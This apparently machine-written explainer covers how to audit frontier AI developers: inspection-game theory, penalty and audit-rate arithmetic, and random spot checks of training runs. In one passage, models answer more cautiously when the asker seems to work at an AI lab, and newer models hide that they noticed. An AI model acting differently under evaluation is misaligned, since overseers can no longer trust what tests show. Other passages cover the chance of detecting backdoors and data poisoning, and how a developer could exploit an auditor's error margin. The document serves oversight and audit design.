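# How to audit AI developers who know the audit rules

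## What an audit of an AI developer is, and what the developer knows in advance

In an audit, a qualified party systematically checks what an organisation does, records and claims, then reports whether the claims are true and whether the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. Company accounts and food supply chains are routinely audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems get less outside scrutiny than either, and aims to close the gap for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

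Their definition of a frontier AI audit covers verifying a company's specific claims, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluating its systems and practices against a standard. Both require an outside party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". A journalist or academic who tests a public chatbot does useful work, but it isn't an audit in this sense.

### The three parties

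The overseer is the body that sets the audit plan and acts on the results, typically a regulator. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and undergoes the audit. The auditor does the checking, and may or may not work for the overseer. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort possible auditors by their distance from the developer: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer chooses or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as a public agency. They studied nine auditing regimes in other industries and found that the work was divided very differently among them. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

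The main argument for using outside auditors is about incentives. A developer has to decide whether its system is safe to release while racing to release it, and Brundage and colleagues note that this pressures internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders also bring expertise and ways of thinking that the company lacks.

Auditing AI developers is a new practice. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Legislators have proposed firmer requirements. In September 2026, Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was not yet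 a standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

### What there is to audit

The most familiar target of an audit is a model's behaviour. The auditor gives the model tasks and records what it does. Some tasks are designed to provoke it into doing something dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack. But according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

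An audit of a training run examines what the company did rather than what the model does. It may check how much computing power the run used, or whether the company trained something it has not disclosed. These questions became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that the slowdown was real.

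Auditors can also check security, for instance whether an intruder could steal the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). And they can check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have published a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing the risks of their systems that sets thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the promised tests and acted on the results.

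Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a developer may use a powerful model internally and never sell it. An auditor who saw only the public products would miss that model.

### The rule, the draw and the test

Audits change behaviour partly because companies expect them, so it matters what a company knows in advance. Suppose a developer ships eight releases a year. Proper safety testing before each one is slow, and the developer would like to skimp. The overseer announces that it will audit one release in four, and picks two of the eight at random. For each audited release, the auditor checks the developer's safety records and asks the model 1,000 questions. The model passes if it handles at least 95% of them safely.

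The announcement is the audit rule: who faces an audit, how, with what probability and with what consequences. If the developer knows only this, it faces a one-in-four chance of an audit on each release. Skimping on one release is a gamble, and skimping on all eight is certain to be exposed if the audits detect any skimping in the releases they cover. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the penalty, but the developer has to take the risk seriously every time. The overseer benefits here from the developer knowing the rule, because audits can't deter a developer that has never heard of them.

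The draw is the set of releases the lottery picks for audit, say releases three and six. If the developer learns the draw early, it can test those two properly and test the other six less carefully. Both audits then find no problems, and the overseer has spent the same money but learned nothing about three quarters of the year's releases.

The test is the metric and the pass mark. Suppose the draw stays secret but the 1,000 questions leak. The developer can then tune every release to those questions without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Keeping the draw secret does not help, because the model would pass on any date, so the test needs separate protection.

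*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a simulation that separates these kinds of knowledge. A company reports a score in each of twelve rounds, and the auditor checks some of them. In one strategy, the company reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and adds five percentage points in all the others. The simulation also includes a schedule in which the auditor picks four rounds at random and then discloses them, which lets the company plan around them as easily as around a fixed calendar.

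Another strategy in Burnat and Davidson's simulation exploits the auditor's statistical test. The auditor flags a report only if it differs from the truth by more than a margin of statistical error, and that margin widens as the sample behind the report shrinks. If the true score is 35% and the company reports 40%, a sample of 1,000 cases with no extra tolerance gives a margin of about three points, and the auditor flags the report. If the company cuts the sample to 100 cases, the margin grows to nearly ten points and the same false report passes. The company only needs to know the formula to do this. Burnat and Davidson did not fit their simulation to the conduct of real companies, so it is evidence that these strategies work against a given rule, but not of how often companies use them.

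An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Krywko describes work from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the adjustment harder to spot. So even if a developer cooperates honestly, an audit could still measure behaviour that ordinary users never see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models do not suspect a check. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, objects that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate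 new problems.

### Looking for faults, or asking for proof

Suppose the developer hands over nothing and the auditor finds nothing. What follows depends on what the audit is for.

In detection, the overseer looks for violations, and the release goes ahead unless someone finds one. In acceptance, the developer must supply evidence that the system meets a requirement, and the system fails the audit without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the move from detection to acceptance as shifting the burden from finding failures afterwards to proving safety with evidence.

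Developers usually seek acceptance through a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence behind each claim. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator rules on it. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) notes that mature high-risk industries already place the burden of proof on the developer. In the United States, for example, the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests, only as an illustration, that a regulator might require developers to keep certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000.

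The two purposes lead to the most different results when the science is weak. Suppose a test barely distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. If the audit's purpose is detection, auditors will find little with the test, and nearly every model will be released. If its purpose is acceptance, an overseer who understands how poor the test is will approve almost no models based on it.

The developer's incentives also differ. Under detection, it benefits from keeping faults hidden, and the main error to avoid is missing a violation. The opposite error is a false alarm, which flags a violation where there is none. Under acceptance, the developer benefits from choosing favorable evidence, for example by running ten evaluations and submitting the best three. The main error there is false acceptance, which means approving a system that does not meet the requirement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge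 that critics blame safety cases in other industries for this kind of false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think they are effective.

### Why a known plan can still work

The reasoning for telling a company how often its auditors will come is from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the 1960s, arms control analysts developed a branch of game theory called inspection games. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace its spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The simplest inspection game has two players with two options each.

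| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | The audit costs money and turns up nothing. The overseer would rather have skipped it. | The auditor catches the violation. The developer would rather have complied. |
| Overseer does not audit | Nobody pays for an audit and nobody breaks a rule. The developer would rather have violated. | The developer profits and the public bears the risk. The overseer would rather have audited. |

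A best response is the action that gives a party the best outcome, given what the other does. If the developer always complies, the overseer does best to stop auditing. Once the audits stop, the developer does best to violate. The overseer then does best to resume auditing, which makes compliance the developer's best response again. No box in the table is stable, because in each one either the developer or the overseer would do better by switching.

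A mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with set probabilities, can be stable. The overseer audits just often enough that the developer gains nothing by violating, and the developer violates just often enough that audits are barely worth their cost. Neither side can then do better by changing its own behaviour alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that this equilibrium is demanding, since the players must be perfectly rational and must randomise deliberately to keep each other indifferent. It is also disappointing, because some violations continue indefinitely.

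The overseer does better if it announces its audit rule first and binds itself to follow it, leaving the developer to pick its best response. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector can commit to the same inspection probability as in the equilibrium without commitment and get full compliance for as long as inspections remain. At that probability, the inspected party gains nothing by cheating, and the inspector could make cheating strictly worse than complying by committing to inspect very slightly more often.

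The overseer must be bound to its announced audit plan. If it expects full compliance, it will be tempted to skip audits to save their cost, and a developer that foresees this will not comply. An announcement alone therefore changes nothing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes this point about commitment in general. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel", a device that decides each inspection with a probability outsiders can verify.

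Conitzer also gives an example of why the rule can be public while the draw stays private. In his game, the leading player earns 1 without commitment and 2 by openly committing to a single action. She can earn almost 2.5 by committing to a random mix of actions, provided the other player sees the probabilities but not the outcome. If he sees the outcome before he moves, she can again earn at most 2.

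The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters because von Stengel's inspected party can count visits. After the last one, it violates in every remaining period until it has committed as many violations as it wants. The developer with eight releases is in the same position. If the two audits fall on releases two and five, it knows by release six that no audits remain, even though no one leaked the draw. A separate one-in-four lottery for each release would prevent this, but the audit bill would be less predictable. Von Stengel's model also assumes that an inspection always catches a violation under way at the time, which is more than any AI audit can do today.

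### The overseer's five choices

An audit plan has to settle five things. Frequency is how often audits happen. It determines the audit probability, which is the chance that a given release, developer or claim is audited. Coverage is the share of items, periods or claims that the auditor examines in an audit, such as all the safety records for a release or a randomly chosen tenth of them. Depth is how thoroughly the auditor examines each item, including what access the auditor has. It drives the detection probability, which is the chance that an audit finds a violation if there is one. Timing is whether audit dates are fixed or random, and how much warning the developer gets. The acceptance rule is the standard that submitted evidence must meet before the overseer approves.

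The first three draw on the same budget. With 100 days of auditors' time, an overseer can run ten audits of ten days or two of fifty, but the short ones may be too shallow to find anything a competent developer wants to hide. The overseer can also use different settings for different matters. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

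## How likely an audit must be to make compliance pay

A developer that is tempted to skimp on safety tests can work out in one line whether an audit rule should stop it. Skimping brings a gain, g, which is whatever the developer makes beyond what it would have made by complying. It might save on testing and sell the product a few weeks sooner. The developer also risks a penalty, F, but pays it only if auditors come and then notice the violation. They come with probability p (the audit probability) and notice with probability d (the detection probability). The expected penalty is therefore p × d × F, and compliance pays when

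p × d × F ≥ g

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968, and Rauhut and Junker (2009) restate his model in nearly the same form in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Specialists in treaty verification use the same test. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) say that inspections deter violations if the inspected party can expect to do worse by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

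The developer with eight releases a year gains $20 million per release by skimping. The penalty is $100 million per release, and an audit exposes skimping 80% of the time, so a developer that skimps on an audited release expects to pay 0.8 × $100 million = $80 million. For the expected penalty to at least equal the gain, the overseer must audit at least 20/80, or 25%, of releases. At exactly 25%, skimping gains the developer nothing on average, and at 26% it loses the developer an average of $0.8 million per release.

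The condition assumes that auditors never accuse an innocent developer. If they do, complying is less attractive, because a compliant developer sometimes pays the penalty too. With a false alarm rate of a, compliance pays when p × (d − a) × F ≥ g, so no fine is large enough to deter violations if auditors accuse the innocent as often as the guilty. A false alarm rate of 5% raises the required audit probability from 25% to about 27%. A rate of 30% raises it to 40%, and at 60% the overseer has to audit every release.

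### When neither side commits

So far the audit probability has been a fixed number. But the overseer chooses it, and audits cost money. Suppose each audit costs c = 2, and a violation does 50 of harm to the public unless an audit detects it in time. The overseer decides whether to audit a release without knowing if the developer skimped, and the developer decides whether to skimp without knowing if auditors will come. These are the average results for each combination:

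| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | Overseer −2, developer 0 | Overseer −12, developer −60 |
| Overseer does not audit | Overseer 0, developer 0 | Overseer −50, developer +20 |

The −12 is the cost of the audit plus the harm from the one violation in five that it misses (0.2 × 50 = 10). The −60 is the developer's gain of 20 minus an expected penalty of 80. The overseer counts harm to the public as its own loss but doesn't count fines as income.

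As in the version without numbers, no box is stable and both sides randomise. The overseer audits 25% of the time, so the developer neither gains nor loses by skimping. The developer's rate is the one at which an audit is just worth its cost. Auditing a violator averts 0.8 × 50 = 40 of harm on average and costs 2, so the overseer breaks even when 2/40, or 5%, of releases involve a violation. The overseer would stop auditing if the rate were lower and audit every release if it were higher.

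The overseer's expected loss is 2.5 per release, or 20 over eight releases. Audits account for 0.5 of the loss per release, since each audit adds 2 to the loss and happens a quarter of the time. The other 2 is harm from violations that no audit exposed. The 5% could mean that every developer skimps at random on one release in twenty, or that one developer in twenty always skimps and the other nineteen never do, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

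### What commitment is worth

If the overseer instead moves first and commits to auditing slightly more than 25% of releases, the developer does better by complying every time. There is then no harm, and the overseer loses only the cost of auditing, about 0.5 per release. The audit rate barely changes, but the yearly loss falls from 20 to about 4 because the developer no longer skimps on one release in twenty.

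Von Stengel traces the first model of this idea to a 1962 memorandum on arms control that Melvin Dresher wrote for the RAND Corporation. In Dresher's model, an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses. Commitment gives the inspector no advantage in a zero-sum game, because the inspector's best mixed strategy guarantees the same average result whether or not the opponent knows the probabilities.

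In 1966, Michael Maschler instead assumed that an inspector who catches a violation is still worse off than if everyone had complied, because a caught violation means the inspection regime has failed. Both sides then prefer compliance to a caught violation, and the inspector can use that shared preference by announcing its inspection probabilities and keeping to them. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In the running example, the overseer loses 12 when it audits a violator and only 2 when it audits a developer that complies, so Maschler's assumption holds.

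Avenhaus and colleagues end their survey of the field with leadership, which they think suits inspection. One reason is that the inspector can announce a plan to inspect, but the inspected party can't announce a plan to violate because the law already obliges it to comply. Leadership also fits the facts better than the 5% solution does. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on verification, points out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and examines which inspection strategies deter violations. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the approach to inspections that can raise false alarms. They also conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will comply if the inspector announces its procedures in advance.

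### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once audits deter violations, they find none and look like a waste. After ten years of clean reports, a finance ministry would reasonably ask why it is still paying for them.

An overseer that thinks ahead has a reason not to skip audits. Skipping one audit that the lottery called for saves 2, but if developers notice and go back to gambling, the expected loss on each later release rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the next release cancels the saving. This reasoning holds only if developers can see whether audits happen and whoever controls the budget cares about the harm. The overseer pays for the audit, while the public suffers the harm, perhaps years later and under a different government.

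Besides his roulette wheel, von Stengel suggests writing an overall inspection frequency into the treaty. For AI, a legislature could set the audit rate in statute and protect the funding for it, so that skipping audits would be illegal. A later legislature could repeal the statute, but repeal is slow and public, so although developers would know when to start skimping, the overseer would know when to expect it.

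Delegation makes the promise harder to police, because an overseer who pays an outside firm to audit and sees only how many violations it reports can't always tell a lazy firm from a diligent one. Suppose the gain from skimping on a release is spread evenly between 0 and 40. If the firm audits 10% of releases, it deters only developers with gains below 8, so 80% of releases involve a violation, and the firm catches 6.4 violators per hundred releases. If it audits 40%, only 20% of releases involve a violation, and it again catches 6.4 per hundred.

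*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, proves that when several levels of monitoring produce the same observable outcome, the authority can get only the lowest of them from its agent, unless the agent strongly wants to curb crime for its own sake. In this example, the overseer can fix the problem by counting the audits the firm carries out as well as the violations it finds.

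### The paradox of penalties

When the overseer can't commit, doubling the fine to 200 doesn't change the number of violations in equilibrium.

The developer now has more to lose, so an audit rate of 12.5% is enough to leave it indifferent between complying and violating, and the overseer cuts its auditing to that level. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends on when the overseer finds an audit worth its cost, and the fine doesn't change that. An audit still costs 2 and still averts 40 of harm when there is a violation. The overseer's loss also stays at 2.5, since it saves 0.25 per release on audits but the additional violations it fails to catch do 0.25 more harm to the public.

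The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this argument around 1990 and summarised it as "Penalty has no impact on crime." Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls it the strategic incentive effect, because each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. By the same logic, reducing violations requires changing the overseer's incentives. If an audit cost 1 instead of 2, the violation rate would fall to 2.5%.

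Letting the overseer keep the fines would also work. Catching a violator would then be worth 150 (50 in averted harm and 100 in income), and the violation rate would fall to about 1.7%. Higher fines would again reduce violations, because they would make audits more rewarding for the overseer. But an overseer funded by fines has a reason to find violations even where there are none.

Commitment removes the paradox because an overseer bound to its audit rate can't respond to a higher fine by quietly auditing less, so the developer bears the whole increase. Suppose the law fixes the audit rate at 25%. With a fine of 90, the expected penalty is 18, less than the gain of 20, and the developer skimps on every release. With a fine of 110, the expected penalty is 22, and the developer stops. If the fine is already high enough to deter skimping, raising it further lets the overseer openly announce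 a lower audit rate and save money. At a fine of 200, a committed overseer can deter skimping by auditing just over 12.5% of releases, and its loss falls to about 0.25.

A legislature that raises the fine should therefore fix the audit rate at the same time, because raising the fine alone gives the overseer a reason to audit less.

### What happens in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another. The other half were inspectors, who could each pay 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 points for catching a theft. A successful theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. The fine was 6 points for half of the thirty rounds and 25 points for the other half. Some sessions started with the low fine and others with the high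 one.

In equilibrium, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the experiments, both fell. Theft dropped by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15, according to Rauhut's slides on the same experiments, *Crime and Punishment* (2006).

Inspectors changed how often they inspected in the predicted direction, but only by about a quarter of the predicted amount. When the fine was low, they inspected too little, so theft paid and people stole more than predicted. When the fine was high, they inspected too much, and theft fell. The thieves seem to have responded quite sensibly to the inspection they actually faced. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not as rational as game theory requires. I would add a narrower reading that the data support, which is that inspectors who are slow to adjust behave rather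 like inspectors who have committed to an inspection rate.

Nobody in the Leipzig experiment announced an inspection rate, so it covers only the game without commitment. The participants also played for just a few euros. An AI company with lawyers and analysts may calculate more carefully than they did, and a regulator with a fixed annual budget may adjust even more slowly.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment on what people infer from a fine, with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. The fine ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. In some groups a participant chose it, and in others a computer drew it at random. The person who could take the points saw the fine but not the chance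 of detection.

When a participant chose the fine, higher fines went with more monitoring, the reverse of what the paradox would suggest. When takers guessed the chance of detection at each level of fine, about a third expected more monitoring with higher fines, a third expected less, and the rest saw no clear link. On average, their guesses hardly changed with the fine. Higher fines still reduced taking, but only because the penalty was larger. So an overseer that audits a lot has to announce its audit rate rather than rely on a heavy fine to make it known.

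The same game arises in training AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model one AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, how often the first system behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the first system's temptation and penalty. They also show that learning systems do not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. On programming tasks, this cut false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The experiment tests adjustable rewards rather than the paradox itself, and a regulator can't revise its penalties as often as rewards can be adjusted in training.

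### When the prize is too large

Suppose skimping lets a developer release first in a race, and being first is worth 300. Even if the overseer audits every release, the expected penalty under the old fine is at most 80, so the developer skimps every time and expects to keep at least 220.

| Gain (g) | Penalty (F) | Audit probability needed when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 25% |
| 20 | 200 | 12.5% |
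| 80 | 100 | 100% |
| 300 | 100 | None is enough |
| 300 | 375 | 100% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 25% |

With a gain of 300, audits deter violations only if the fine is at least 375, and at 375 the overseer has to audit every release. With a smaller fine, audits can't prevent violations, but they are still useful for finding them. Each audit costs 2 and averts 40 of harm on average, so the overseer should audit every release, which reduces its loss per release from 50 to 12.

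Laws usually cap fines, and how a cap applies matters as much as its size. Suppose the cap of 100 applies to a whole year rather than to each release, and the overseer audits each release with a 25% probability, which is enough to make skimping on a single release unprofitable. A developer that skimps on all eight of its releases that year gains 160. It has an 83% chance of being exposed by at least one audit, but it never pays more than 100, so its expected penalty is only 83 and skimping on every release is profitable. A company's wealth also limits what it can pay. If a start-up has only 50 to lose, a fine of 100 deters it no more than a fine of 50, and the overseer has to audit half of its releases.

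Blocking the release partly solves this problem. If the overseer stops the product before launch, the developer pays the fine and loses both the gain from skimping and B, the amount a compliant product would have earned during the block. Compliance now pays when p × d × (g + B + F) ≥ g. With a gain of 300, a fine of 100 and a block that costs the developer nothing beyond the gain, the overseer needs to audit about 94% of releases. If the block also costs the developer 600 in lost sales, 37.5% is enough.

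A block is well suited to a race because delay hurts a developer most when being first matters most. But the block has to come before launch. After that, the developer has already collected part of the gain, and if it has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. The overseer must also be willing to block a product that customers, and perhaps the government itself, are waiting for. That is unpopular, and a developer that expects the overseer to back down will treat B as zero.

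Closer surveillance after a violation is another possible sanction. Von Stengel ends his game at the first caught violation partly because a known violator can expect much tighter surveillance. Tighter surveillance penalizes a developer if audits are burdensome or if it had planned to skimp again, but it has little effect on a developer that wanted to cheat only once, on the release that decided the race.

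### Gains the overseer cannot see

An overseer rarely knows how much a developer gains by skimping, and the developer, who has a better idea, has no reason to tell. If the overseer has to guess, it should guess high, because guessing too low does much more harm than guessing too high.

If an overseer commits to auditing 24% of releases when the true threshold is 25%, the developer skimps every time and the overseer loses about 41 per release. Without a commitment it would have lost only 2.5, because it could have responded to violations by auditing more. If it commits to 35%, it spends an extra 0.2 per release and deters any developer that gains up to 28 from skimping. An overseer that commits to a rate therefore needs to set it well above the threshold and announce how it will raise the rate if violations appear.

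Tying the fine to the gain would reduce the guesswork. If the penalty is always five times the gain, an audit rate of 25% deters every developer, whether it stands to gain 2 or 300. Von Stengel proves a related result for a game in which the inspected party may attempt several violations of different value. The inspector can use the same probabilities without knowing how many violations have already succeeded, but only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The overseer would still have to estimate the gain after catching a violation. That is easier than estimating it beforehand because there may be sales figures and internal emails to examine, but the value of winning a race is hard to prove in court even afterward.

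### Harms that no fine can repair

The deterrence condition does not depend on the size of the harm. A developer weighs its own gain against its own penalty, so the same 25% audit probability deters it whether a violation would cause the public 50 or 50,000 units of harm. If deterrence worked perfectly, the overseer would not need to audit a dangerous release more often than a harmless one.

Auditing a quarter of releases won't deter every violation. Some developers will misjudge the odds, and some employees will cut corners without their managers' knowledge. Suppose that 1% of releases involve a violation whatever the audit rate. Audits miss 80% of these violations if the overseer audits 25% of releases, and 20% if it audits every release. Auditing every release costs an extra 1.5 per release. If each missed violation does harm of 50, the extra audits avert only 0.3 of expected harm per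 release, so they aren't worth the money. They break even at a harm of 250. Above that, the overseer should audit every release, even though auditing a quarter would be enough to deter a developer that calculates the odds correctly.

This calculation depends on detecting the violation in time to prevent the harm. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus call the longest acceptable delay the critical time, after which finding the violation no longer serves the purpose of the agreement. For some AI risks, such as a thief copying the weights or a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the critical time may end before or soon after release. A later audit can still support a fine, and the prospect of a fine may deter the next developer, but it does not undo the damage. For those risks, the overseer needs to audit before release and have the power to block it.

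## How much to check, and how deeply

The running example assumed that an audit exposes skimping 80% of the time. A real audit's chance of exposing it depends on the audit's coverage and depth.

### The arithmetic of a spot check

Suppose a developer hands over 1,000 records of safety tests for one release, and 100 of them describe tests that nobody ran. The auditor can't run all 1,000 tests itself, so it picks some records at random and runs the tests they describe.

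A single pick has a 90% chance of landing on a genuine record. Two picks both land on genuine records 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and ten picks all do so 35% of the time. In general, if a share s of the items is false and the auditor draws k of them at random, every false item escapes with probability at most

(1 − s)^k

The true figure is slightly lower because the auditor doesn't draw the same record twice, so each genuine record it removes raises the share of false ones among those left. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record it draws.

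An overseer can turn the formula round and ask how many draws it needs.

| Share of items that are false | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95%, a good shortcut is to divide three by the share.

The number of records an auditor needs to check barely depends on the total. If a tenth of the records are false, 29 random draws will find at least one false record about 95% of the time, whether there are 1,000 records or a billion. With 100 records, the chance is 97%. This makes spot checks attractive for auditing AI, where there are enormous numbers of records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an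 auditor can later demand the originals behind any fingerprints it chooses. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, an auditor who demands 3,200 originals at random will detect the misreporting 96% of the time, however much traffic there was.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to audits of whether a developer's staff understand the research that AI does for them. If 25% of the work would fail such an audit, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%. At low failure rates, the proposal therefore relies on auditors to follow signs of risk when they choose what to examine.

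### Re-running pieces of a training run

An auditor can use a spot check to test whether a developer trained a model the way it claims. The auditor reruns a short stretch of training from the same saved weights, with the same data in the same order, and should get almost the same result if the claim is true. Repeating the whole run would not be conclusive, even if the auditor could afford it, because training starts from random weights and two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights.

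In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a checking system on this fact. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the trainer later altered the weights. A random draw then selects some segments. For each one, the verifier loads the starting weights, runs the 50 steps, and measures how far its result is from the trainer's reported ending weights. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance, the run fails.

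The team tested this on three small neural networks with a cheating trainer that stopped early and made up the rest of the record. The trainer submitted its last genuine weights for every segment it had skipped. The verifier drew ten segments per run.

| Share of the run that is fabricated | Most that should pass, by the formula | Share that passed, across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
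| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is well above the bound. It comes from an image classifier for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed, and Nguyen and colleagues traced each of the 22. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. That should have happened in about 30% of runs but happened in 47%, which is bad luck to be expected a little over 1% of the time in a batch this size. In the remaining run, the verifier drew the one segment during which the trainer had stopped working. The trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, within the network's tolerance of 0.65. The formula misses this case because it treats a segment as either genuine or false, and a partly false one can pass if the tolerance is loose.

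Ten draws are too few to catch light fabrication. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a verifier must draw 29 segments to catch 95% of runs in which 10% of the segments are fabricated. Checking those segments takes one to four seconds of computing on these networks. In total, the verifier uses 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining, mainly because it first trains its own reference model. It needs that model to set the tolerance, which it can do only by seeing how closely its own segments reproduce.

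These networks had at most 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has, and the cheat was crude. Researchers have shown that forging records that pass an earlier version of this check can take less compute than honest training. Nguyen and colleagues did not test their system against such forgeries.

The trainer must also not learn which segments will be checked before it has committed the whole run. If the verifier picks ten segments and reveals each pick during training, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest, much like the developer in von Stengel's game after the last inspection. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment its own independent chance of selection.

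A similar system works on models large enough to be commercially useful. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and never sees the weights. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the job into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company commits to hashes of the data passing between blocks. The customer then picks blocks, and a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that the company can't tamper with, recomputes them. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks ten has about a 65% chance of detecting it. On a model with eight billion parameters, keeping the records lengthened training by 18% to 36%, and the enclave took 21 to 76 seconds to recompute each block, depending on block size.

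### Where sampling fails

Suppose that only one of the 1,000 safety records is false, and it is the one that matters, such as the result of a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor who checks ten records at random has a 1% chance of finding it. With random sampling, the chance of finding a single false record equals the share of records checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 950.

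Audits hardly deter falsification if each has only a 1% chance of detecting it. Even if the overseer audited every release in the running example, a developer that falsified the decisive record would face an expected fine of $1 million against a gain of $20 million.

A developer who knows that the auditor checks only a sample has an incentive to concentrate its cheating in a few places, where the sample is more likely to miss it. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a cloud company skips half of the training steps, it has to fabricate half of all the blocks, and a customer who checks 5% of blocks catches it 99% of the time. If the company alters a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, it may touch only one block, and a customer who checks half of all blocks then catches it half of the time. If a trainer plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) by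 tampering with one segment, the ten draws that Nguyen and colleagues use would find it between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

Auditors can catch much more cheating if they know where it has to happen. Poisoned training data, for example, can enter only through the input blocks, which receive the data. In one of Jin and colleagues' set-ups, where a tenth of the data is poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks catches the poisoning 36% of the time. Checking 10% of the input blocks catches it 98% of the time and takes less work.

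Inspectors in other fields have long worked within these limits. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) tells plant inspectors that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent", only that infestation is below some level, with a stated degree of confidence. For the same reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the smallest violation that would matter. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the agency judges a sample by its chance of including at least one defective item if the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. If a store holds 400 containers and a thief would have to empty 20 of them (5%) to collect that much, checking 59 is enough for a 95% chance of finding an emptied one. Inspectors may well miss a thief who empties only one container, but it would not hold enough material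 for a bomb.

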